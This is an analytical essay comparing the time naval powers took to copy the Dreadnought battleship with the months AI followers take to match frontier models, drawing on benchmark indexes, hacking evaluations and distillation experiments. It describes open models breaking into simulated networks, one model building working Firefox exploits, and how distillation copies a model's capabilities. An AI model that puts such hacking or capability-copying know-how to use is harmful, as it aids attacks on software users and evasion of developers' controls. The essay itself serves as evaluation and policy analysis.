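In the summer of 1914 British yards were finishing two battleships for the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans had ordered one, *Reşadiye*, from Vickers in 1911. They had bought the other from Brazil as a hull and renamed it *Sultan Osman-ı Evvel*. Public collections raised part of the money, and an Ottoman crew had already arrived on the Tyne to take *Sultan Osman* home. At the beginning of August, days before Britain entered the war, Churchill ordered British forces to seize both ships. They joined the British fleet as HMS *Erin* and HMS *Agincourt*.

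Chile was a friendly neutral and an important source of nitrates, so Britain negotiated instead. It bought *Almirante Latorre* in September 1914, completed the ship as HMS *Canada* and sold it back in 1920. All three ships fought for Britain at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The orders gave Britain three extra battleships when it most needed them, and the buyers had already paid for much of the work.

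Greece also depended on foreign suppliers. It ordered a battleship, *Salamis*, from a German yard, with guns from Bethlehem Steel in the United States. The First World War cut the yard off from the guns, which Bethlehem sold to Britain, and Greece never received the ship.

Argentina received its two battleships in the winter of 1914–15, because its supplier was neutral. Whether an order survived the war depended on where the buyer had placed it. A buyer in 1910 could hardly have known which countries would be fighting in 1914.

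The Ottomans found a replacement within two weeks. The German battlecruiser *Goeben*, one of the two ships whose early contracts had alarmed the Admiralty in 1909, was in the Mediterranean when the war began. It escaped the British and reached Constantinople, and in August Germany nominally transferred it to the Ottoman navy, with its German admiral and crew still aboard. In late October it took part in an attack on Russian ports that brought the empire into the war. The Ottomans had acquired a modern capital ship faster than any other state in the table, but its crew answered to Germany.

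### Germany and the Soviet Union return to battleships

Germany and Russia both completed their last battleships of the First World War in 1917, and neither completed another for two decades. Germany and the Soviet Union both resumed building battleships in the 1930s, but only Germany completed any, finishing four.

The Treaty of Versailles limited German armoured ships to 10,000 tons. In 1933 the navy commissioned *Deutschland*, nominally within that limit, with six 11-inch guns. It was too weak to fight a real battleship, but it mattered industrially because Krupp had to design and make new heavy guns and turrets for it and its two sisters. German yards also built cruisers throughout the 1920s.

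That experience shortened the next step. In 1934 Germany began planning two much larger ships, *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*. The navy wanted 15-inch guns but accepted nine 11-inch guns on each ship, because Krupp could develop their turrets from those of *Deutschland* and supply them years sooner. *Gneisenau* took 36 months from keel laying in May 1935 to entry into service in May 1938. *Bismarck*, with the 15-inch guns, took 50 months, from July 1936 to August 1940. Counting from 1934, Germany needed about four years to return to battleship building with weaker guns and about six to get the guns it wanted.

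The Soviet Union started from a lower base. Imperial Russia had completed seven dreadnoughts with foreign technical help, but revolution and civil war had wrecked the industry and scattered its skilled workers. In 1936 Stalin's government approved a huge battleship programme. It wanted 15 ships of the largest type, the *Sovetsky Soyuz* class, each to displace about 59,000 tons and carry nine 16-inch guns.

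Armour was the worst problem. The ships needed side armour up to 420 mm thick, and Soviet mills could not reliably harden the face of plates thicker than about 230 mm. The designers had to accept inferior plate for the thickest parts. In 1939 the mills delivered only about a fifth of the armour due that year, and inspectors rejected more than half of what arrived.

Brown Boveri, a Swiss company, made the first set of turbines for the Soviet Union and licensed a factory in Kharkov to make the others. The factory had not completed one when Germany invaded in June 1941. The Soviet Union also sought foreign designs for whole ships. The Italian firm Ansaldo drew up a battleship design in 1936, and the American naval architects Gibbs & Cox prepared several more. Soviet agents also tried to buy guns and armour, or a complete battleship, in the United States. President Roosevelt was willing, but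 American naval officers discouraged the firms from taking part, and the attempt failed.

The Soviet government also damaged its own programme. The police arrested naval commanders and ship designers during the purges of 1937 and 1938. A new yard at Molotovsk, in the far north, began *Sovetskaya Belorussiya* in December 1939. The authorities cancelled the ship ten months later, after inspectors found that workers had used tens of thousands of substandard rivets.

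Work on *Sovetsky Soyuz* itself began in July 1938, and the ship was about a fifth complete when Germany invaded 35 months later. *Gneisenau* had taken almost the same time to go from keel-laying to service. But the Soviet ship was nearly twice as big, and without the invasion the yard might well have finished it in the mid-1940s. Even so, the Soviet Union had a large steel industry and a dictator who badly wanted battleships, but after five years it had neither enough armour for them nor a single finished gun turret.

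### Gilli and Gilli on why copying has become harder

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Germany's quick answer to *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. It concludes that advanced weapons have become far harder to imitate, despite global trade and computer espionage.

Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation saves time and money only if the imitator can use foreign knowledge without first creating a highly advanced industry of its own, and if that knowledge spreads fairly easily. They think both conditions held before 1914, when a good car or engine maker could switch to weapons and an engineer could often understand a machine by looking at it. The number of parts in a combat aircraft has since risen from hundreds in the 1930s to about 300,000, and each new part can interfere with others.

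Tolerances have tightened too. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's protection against radar. Plans alone are therefore not enough. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced people have it but can't fully write it down. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a nuclear warhead material called Fogbank, because few records survived and almost all the staff who had made it in the 1980s had left.

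Gilli and Gilli say that Germany copied *Dreadnought* in three to five years, despite a late start. They point to range-finding equipment, which the German navy had neglected until it saw how far away the British expected to fight. The navy then developed a new system that performed about as well in its tests as one of the best British instruments. By their figures, 2.45% of British heavy shells and 2.3% of German ones hit at Jutland, which they take as a sign of equal technology.

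China had far more help. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft. It also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, bought and assembled Russian fighters, and spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet its J-20 fighter entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the F-22 and about twenty years after the programme began. Gilli and Gilli judge that it was still inferior in stealth, engines and electronics. By the measure used in the table above, China took about twenty years to enter, compared with 40 months for Germany with *Nassau*.

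Some of the article's evidence is weaker than the rest. It compares Krupp's armour with the older Harvey armour to show that Germany was ahead, but British yards had been fitting Krupp-type armour since the late 1890s. It also states that China saved only 14 to 20% on the price of each aircraft, but the prices it quotes, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30%.

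### Farley's objection and the authors' reply

Robert Farley, a political scientist who writes on military technology, brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2019 column for The Diplomat, *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property*. He thought the argument might overturn the common belief that first-mover advantage was shrinking. He raised several objections in a second column.

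Farley calls *Dreadnought* an "architectural" innovation, meaning that it combined existing technologies in a new way. Stealth, by contrast, came out of cutting-edge research. He notes that Japan and the United States thought of a ship with only big guns before Britain did, but built theirs more slowly. If so, Germany's success shows that a new combination of existing technologies is easy to copy, and a better modern comparison would be something like guided bombs and missiles, which also combine known parts and which China has mastered much better than stealth.

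The historical record mostly supports the view that several navies had the idea for a ship like *Dreadnought* at about the same time. 1914-1918-online reports that the Admiralty knew of American, Italian and Japanese plans for such ships before it designed *Dreadnought*, and the Kaiser's approval in March 1905 shows that Germany was moving in the same direction.

Gilli and Gilli answered in the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They accept that some kinds of innovation are harder to copy than others, but say their theory is about change over 150 years, which in their view outweighs such differences. *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day, however it is classified. They also doubt that it was an architectural innovation, because its turbines had only recently become usable in warships and equipment for aiming at long range was still being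 developed. If *Dreadnought* counts as architectural, they argue, so does the F-22, which combined improved versions of the stealth, engines and sensors of earlier American aircraft.

The last point is a fair reply to Farley's contrast between the two cases. The point about turbines is weaker, because *Nassau* didn't have any. Germany matched the rearrangement in 34 months and needed another one to three years for turbines. This roughly fits the paper's range of three to five years, but it also suggests that Farley is right that the rearrangement was the easy part.

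Farley also objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) replies that coming second may be worth little, since a small flaw can make a stealth aircraft visible. It adds that the technology had hardly spread in thirty years, although a Soviet physicist had published the underlying theory in 1962. These claims describe the position in early 2019. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35, so the gap has probably narrowed.

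The comparison is also weak because Germany and China started from different positions. Germany in 1906 was one generation of ships behind and had a full set of suppliers, whereas China in the late 1990s had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A closer naval parallel for China would be Spain in 1908 or the Soviet Union in 1936, which both lacked much of the necessary industry. Spain needed British firms throughout, and the Soviet Union failed to finish a battleship.

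Gilli and Gilli name the Soviet Union under Stalin among the powers that could easily imitate foreign weapons. In an interview with the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady, they reject the view that a state with enough political will can always catch up, but say this was closer to the truth in the first half of the twentieth century. The failure of the *Sovetsky Soyuz* class suggests that political will wasn't enough for battleships even then. Gilli and Gilli argue that an imitator needs the right industry and experience before it can use what it learns, which explains the Soviet failure well. This may also explain a good part of the difference between Germany and China, even if technology had not changed over the century. Greater complexity may well explain the rest, but two cases are too few to separate the two causes.

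Farley also complains that the article says too little about the arms trade, which is a serious omission for battleships. Most of the states that acquired dreadnoughts without an established industry bought them openly. Japan advanced through a contract with Vickers that included plans and training, which pass on tacit knowledge much better than stolen documents do. Buying does not guarantee success, though, since China has also had licences and foreign instructors and still struggled with engines.

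### Who was able to follow

For countries that already had a battleship industry, the decision to build dreadnoughts mattered more than the difficulty of building them. Germany's *Nassau* entered service 34 months after Britain's *Dreadnought*, and the American *Michigan* 37 months after. France and Italy started later, and their first dreadnoughts entered service only in 1913, after 38 and 43 months of construction.

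States without a battleship industry had to buy their ships, at least at first. A new ship took about three years to get, and one already under construction could take less than a year, so a rich state could in principle have assembled a small battle fleet faster than Germany switched to dreadnoughts. This was possible only while foreign yards were free to sell, and by 1922 most yards that could build battleships were in countries that had signed the Washington treaty, which restricted such sales.

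After the First World War, few outsiders could still have built their own battleships. Austria-Hungary had completed four dreadnoughts with its own guns and armour, but the empire broke up in 1918. Italy received the yard at Trieste that had built three of them, while the Škoda gun works at Pilsen went to Czechoslovakia, which had no coast. Russia had lost much of its skilled workforce, and Spain was still waiting for parts in 1921. That left Germany, which had the firms and the experience, but the Treaty of Versailles prevented it from using them.

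## Benchmark measurements of how far AI followers trail

Germany's *Nassau* entered service 34 months after *Dreadnought*, whereas the best AI followers since 2023 have usually matched a leader's earlier score within three to ten months. The range is wide because analysts disagree about who counts as a follower, which tests to use, and how close a score must be to count as a match.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

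No single test works for both a 2023 model and a 2026 one. New models get nearly full marks on the old benchmarks, and old models would get almost nothing on the new ones. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, deals with this through item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard the tests are and how able the candidates are at the same time. scaling01 explains that each benchmark gets two numbers. Its difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability. In the standard form of the method,

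expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the scores on record. The predictions can be good. Anthropic's own version of the index implies that Claude 3 Opus should score slightly under 50% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and it actually scored 50.4%.

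Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other scores shift as new results come in. In the October 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5. By May 2026 the two models were less than three points apart. A gap therefore means little unless both scores come from the same edition of the index.

The October 2025 analysis tracked the best score by any model and the best score by an open-weight model over time. At each score the open models had reached, it measured how many months they trailed. The average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI rounded to three in its headline. Individual lags varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

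The four-month average for 2026 comes instead from Epoch AI's day-by-day count, which ran from 1 January to 28 May. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI of 151.6, on 20 April. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5. By the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. By 28 May it was more than six months behind, because no open model with a higher ECI had replaced it.

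For its main figure, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the whole index each time, rather than using the raw scores. The open model counts as level with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of these trials. Suppose Kimi K2.6 passes that test against every leader up to GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, but fails it against GPT-5.3-Codex, which took the record on 5 February 2026. The count would then start on 5 February, and the lag on 28 May would be just under four months. This tolerance accounts for the whole difference between Epoch AI's average lag of four months and its stricter average of six.

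A rough check supports the stricter figure. Over those five months, the open models were on average eight points behind. The top score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, gaining eight points takes about seven months.

Epoch AI notes that the 2026 lag is slightly longer than the earlier one. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well within the first estimate's confidence interval and the two estimates used different methods. As Epoch AI warned then, the October analysis also overstated the gap at that point, because several open models had too few results to get a score. One of them, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, later scored 145.8, above the 142.2 of the DeepSeek model that had appeared to lead the open models.

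### The main measurements

Two other groups measured the lag with their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British institute AISI in July 2026, reports results on hacking tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August 2026 article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports how long open models took to match particular closed ones. The table gives the models and dates behind each figure.

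| Source | Followers | Models and dates | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open-weight | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | open-weight | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese | from 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| AISI | open-weight | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | hacking | 4–7 months |
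| Cloutier and colleagues | open-weight | Kimi K2.6 against Claude Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | coding, research and office tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight | published September 2026 | reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight | GLM-5.3, published October 2026 | Cyber ECI, an index for hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why Chinese models have the longer average

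The Chinese and open-weight groups overlap heavily, so the table does not show that Chinese developers are three months behind other open-weight developers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai belong to both groups because they are Chinese and publish their weights. The open-weight group also includes American and French models, such as Meta's Llama series and Mistral's models, while the Chinese group includes closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

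Most of the difference probably comes from the early years. Since July 2024 the best open models have mostly been Chinese, and the lag is nearly the same for all open models and for Chinese ones alone. Before then, Chinese models were noticeably further behind. Epoch AI's Chinese average goes back to 2023 and includes lags of up to 14 months, about as long as DeepSeek-V2 took to match GPT-4. A few lags that long would raise the average considerably.

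Judging China by its open models doesn't seem to have understated its position, at least in the spring of 2026. Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model, came out on the same day as the open Kimi K2.6 and scored 1.4 points lower.

### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can see the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model on them, either deliberately or because its training data happened to include them. It can also train the model on closely similar tasks. The questions in a private benchmark are secret, which makes both harder.

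Followers look considerably further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. The threshold method that put DeepSeek's R1 about 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview was applied in 2026 to nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, with about 110 threshold crossings in all. It gives a lag of roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

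Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and plausibly suggests that this is because their developers work harder to raise public scores. For example, Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks of its choosing, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that on FrontierMath, a set of mostly secret mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

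The eight-to-ten-month figure also has flaws. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have raised closed models' scores. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the decisions about which crossings to accept, though people overruled it in some cases. These flaws would mostly make the measured lag on private tests longer, so the true difference between public and private tests may be smaller than a factor of two. The difference is unlikely to be zero, since Epoch AI also finds that open models do worse on private tests.

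The measured lag also depends on the choice of public tests. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 trailed by about a month and a half on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the ECI, its lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, where Moonshot's models are strong, make up 58% of the Intelligence Index.

### Hacking tasks

AISI ran two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

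The second test used simulated company networks, which the model had to break into and cross without help. One network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

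AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It is unclear whether the gap will stay narrow. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and neither of the open models it tested had come close to them. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months is for a newer open model on different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again since July.

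A follower can be several months behind and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If an agreement is meant to keep such a capability out of general circulation, when the first open model acquires it matters more than how far ahead the leaders are by then.

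### How long it takes to match a particular model

Cloutier and colleagues argue that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, and divide the period since 2022 into three eras, each with its own tests. In each era a leading company makes an advance, and the others work out how it was done. They rescaled the scores so that the best model of each era got 100 on each test.

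The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months later but was still 12 points behind o1-preview on an average of several tests. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an improved R1 in May 2025, a lag of 8.5 months. The lag is 4.3 months by another method, which counts only the scores that the first R1 did reach.

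In the third era, which covers models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent". This is too strong, because a fall from 8.5 months to six is well short of half, and three eras are very few for a trend, especially when the researchers themselves chose the models, the tests and each era's start date. They also measure only how long followers took to catch up with the first leading models of each era. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5.

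### Models that developers hold back

All these figures use release dates, but developers often finish a model months before outsiders can test it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training increases DeepSeek-V2's lag from 14 months to 21.

This overstates the correction, because DeepSeek also needed some time between training and release. What matters is the difference between the two delays:

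lag in finished models = lag in releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If a leader releases its model four months after finishing it, and a follower releases its own one month after finishing it, then a four-month lag between releases means the follower finished seven months after the leader. scaling01 guesses that American companies' longer safety testing might add about a month.

The measured lag depends heavily on the starting date, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic employees had access to a version of the model, though perhaps not the final one, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and released the closely related Claude Fable 5 in June. Employees therefore had access three and a half months before the June release, a gap almost as long as Epoch AI's average lag for the year.

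Cloutier and colleagues reply that long release delays are not new, so they can't explain why followers now catch up faster. They put the delay before Fable 5 at 114 days, about half of GPT-4's. This is a good answer about the trend, but the delay still hides part of the lead. A leader uses its unreleased model for its own research, so an inspector who knew only the release dates would underestimate how far ahead it was.

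### The nine-month claim of November 2026

In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* argued that American export controls and new defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. It started from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The nine-month figure is a forecast of what would happen if the restrictions worked, and no new measurement supports it.

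The article also cites Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI measured only hacking ability, and compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The article's other evidence is that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. This difference is large, but it doesn't measure how many months Kimi K3.1 Pro trails. Artificial Analysis had also changed its method a few weeks before, which slightly lowered the Chinese scores.

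A lag of nine months is still plausible. The lag on private benchmarks was already eight to ten months earlier in the year, and Chinese models have trailed by as much as 14 months on the ECI. But Epoch AI's last measurement of the general open-weight lag ended in May, and its two autumn figures, for hacking and furniture assembly, were both around seven months. Neither figure shows that the general gap had reached nine months by November.

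### German battleships and AI models compared

Leading AI models go out of date far sooner than battleships did, and a follower gains little by matching an obsolete model. It therefore makes sense to compare each lag, four months for AI and 34 for battleships, with the time the leader took to make its next advance.

For Britain that advance was HMS *Orion*, which entered service in January 1912, about 61 months after *Dreadnought*. *Orion* could fire all ten of its 13.5-inch guns to either side, while *Dreadnought* could fire eight 12-inch guns. *Orion*'s full broadside weighed nearly twice as much. *Nassau* arrived a little over halfway through those 61 months, so Germany had matched *Dreadnought* while its type was still the standard. On the stricter count that also requires turbines, Germany took 68 months, by which time *Orion* was already in service.

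In AI, the top ECI score changes hands much more often. The median model holds it for about seven weeks, although GPT-4 had what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a "record run". Between January and May 2026, the record changed hands four times. A four-month lag is about two and a half times the median tenure, so a follower's model matches one that others have since overtaken twice or more. By this measure, an AI follower is further behind than Germany was.

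However, a new top score often beats the previous one by very little. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.3-Codex's record by 0.7 points, and two weeks later GPT-5.4 Pro beat Gemini's by 1.1. The uncertainty in each score is much larger than these margins, so the order of these models could easily be wrong, whereas naval officers could tell *Orion* from *Dreadnought* without statistics.

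Cloutier and colleagues describe eras that are probably a fairer equivalent. They date the next era from Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, a little over 14 months after o1-preview.

| Follower | Lag | Leader's next advance | Lag as a share of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, *Nassau* | 34 months | *Orion*, after 61 months | 0.56 |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months | next top ECI score, after about 7 weeks | 2.5 |
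| DeepSeek, improved R1 | 8.5 months | Claude Opus 4.5, after 14.4 months | 0.59 |

By this measure, DeepSeek was almost exactly as far behind as Germany. The close match is partly luck, because using the first R1 would give a share of 0.3 and other analysts might choose different start dates for the eras. But it suggests that AI followers are quicker mainly because the whole field moves faster, and that their position relative to the leader may not differ much from Germany's before the war.

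### What the scores leave out

A high average score doesn't mean a model is reliable. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the difference between benchmarks and real jobs. Someone who gives a model a day's work needs to know how often it will spoil that work, and most of the scores used to estimate these lags don't measure that.

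Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model its developer can run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Releasing a model's weights partly makes up for a developer's shortage of chips, because other companies can run the model on their own. One American hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's interface for outside developers had handled at the end of March.

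The measurements are least informative about developers starting from nothing. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, the model used nearly five times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2-70B, released two months earlier, but scored about two points lower. A wealthy state had paid to enter the field and was still well behind GPT-4. Its entry did not affect the measured open-weight lag, because a better open model already existed.

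## Experiments and company reports on copying AI capabilities

Other followers have done much better than Falcon-180B, partly because they copy the leaders. They use methods that the leaders have published or shown to work, hire researchers who know how the leaders operate, build on open-weight models, and train their own models on the leaders' outputs. Experiments show that this last method, distillation, can greatly raise a small model's scores at little cost. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling on a huge scale, but nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress distillation explains.

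### Methods that others have shown to work

Within months of OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024, several other developers had reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of its estimate for o1. The o1 estimate is little more than a guess, because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little additional compute.

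Epoch AI likens this to the four-minute mile. Once one developer has succeeded, the others know the goal is within reach and put their effort into it. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Both examples are successes, and Epoch AI has no matching list of failed attempts.

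A follower that knows a method works still has most of the work to do. Even if it understood the method on the day of its release, it would need its own training run. Epoch AI supposes that this might take three months, during which the leader would keep advancing. Followers also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on compute for experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn exactly what to build from published papers.

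Published methods help the leaders too. DeepSeek has invented several ways of saving compute, and American developers can read about them. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared methods do much to close the gap between followers and leaders. Shared methods probably do more to shorten the time a newcomer needs to enter the field. A company that starts today can use methods that took the leaders years to find, which saves it time even if every rival has read the same papers.

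### Researchers who change employers

Some of the most useful methods are never published. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, explains that a secret about how to train a model may be only a few sentences long, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads to a new employer or country. That makes them much easier to move than the knowledge the United States needed to remake Fogbank. But Toner also counts practical know-how among these secrets, and a newcomer might have to hire a whole team to get enough of it.

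Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as the French company Mistral AI, but others move the opposite way for higher pay. Epoch AI puts the salary of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A newcomer with enough money could outbid these employers, but neither Epoch AI nor Toner estimates how much time a good hire would save it.

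AI companies also lose secrets to theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner describes all three cases but doesn't link any of them to a particular rival model.

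### Building on open weights

A developer that starts from an open-weight model can skip pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from much of the public internet. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an early case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

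Most of the resulting model's ability came from Alibaba's training run. The university could not have repeated that run with 10,750 examples, so it had entered the field by copying existing capabilities rather than building a model from scratch.

Open weights can also spread abilities that came from a closed model. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from the resulting model. An American company that blocks nine distillers out of ten may therefore gain little if the tenth publishes its weights.

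The supply of new open models depends on commercial decisions that developers often reverse. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, but by early 2026 the company was moving towards closed ones. Epoch AI reports that Baidu moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's R1 appeared. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a newcomer can always start from the existing open models. But if releases stopped, those models would soon be out of date.

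### How a model's answers become training data

Toner recounts that Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for models that recognised images and speech. In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher.

In the simplest version, the developer collects many problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the responses. It discards duplicates and wrong answers, then trains the student to predict each remaining response word by word. This training is called supervised fine-tuning. The student learns more from responses that include the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answer, which is why many American developers hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

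According to CNAS, developers also use the stronger teacher model to invent new problems, clean existing data and grade the student's attempts. Grading matters most on long tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether someone has converted a large program into another programming language without breaking any of its features.

Distillation can be much cheaper than reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Suppose, for illustration, that a student solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and a teacher solves it half the time. With reinforcement learning, the developer must generate a hundred attempts on average to get one success, and in the basic version of the method the student learns only that the final answer was right, not which steps mattered. With distillation,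 the developer gets a worked solution after about two requests to the teacher, and the student can learn from every step. The saving is therefore greatest on problems that the student can hardly solve by itself.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation attracts companies short of compute because they can use the worked solution from one expensive query many times. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to do the trial and error itself. The Hindustan Times reports that American companies now devote more than half their compute to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. If so, distillation can shorten the part of training that now uses the most compute.

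### What the distillation experiments found

The best-known experiment used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher and versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the students. Epoch AI reports the scores below. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils, MATH is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA is the graduate-level science test mentioned earlier.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
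|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine-tenths of its teacher's AIME score, and the smallest kept only a little over a third. The students are even smaller relative to R1 than they appear in the table, because R1 has many more parameters in total than it uses for any one word.

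The small students' results varied by test. Even the smallest scored 83.9% on MATH, which makes it look like an inexpensive copy of R1. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%. It probably did worse on GPQA because the test requires a good deal of scientific knowledge, and a small model can store less of it.

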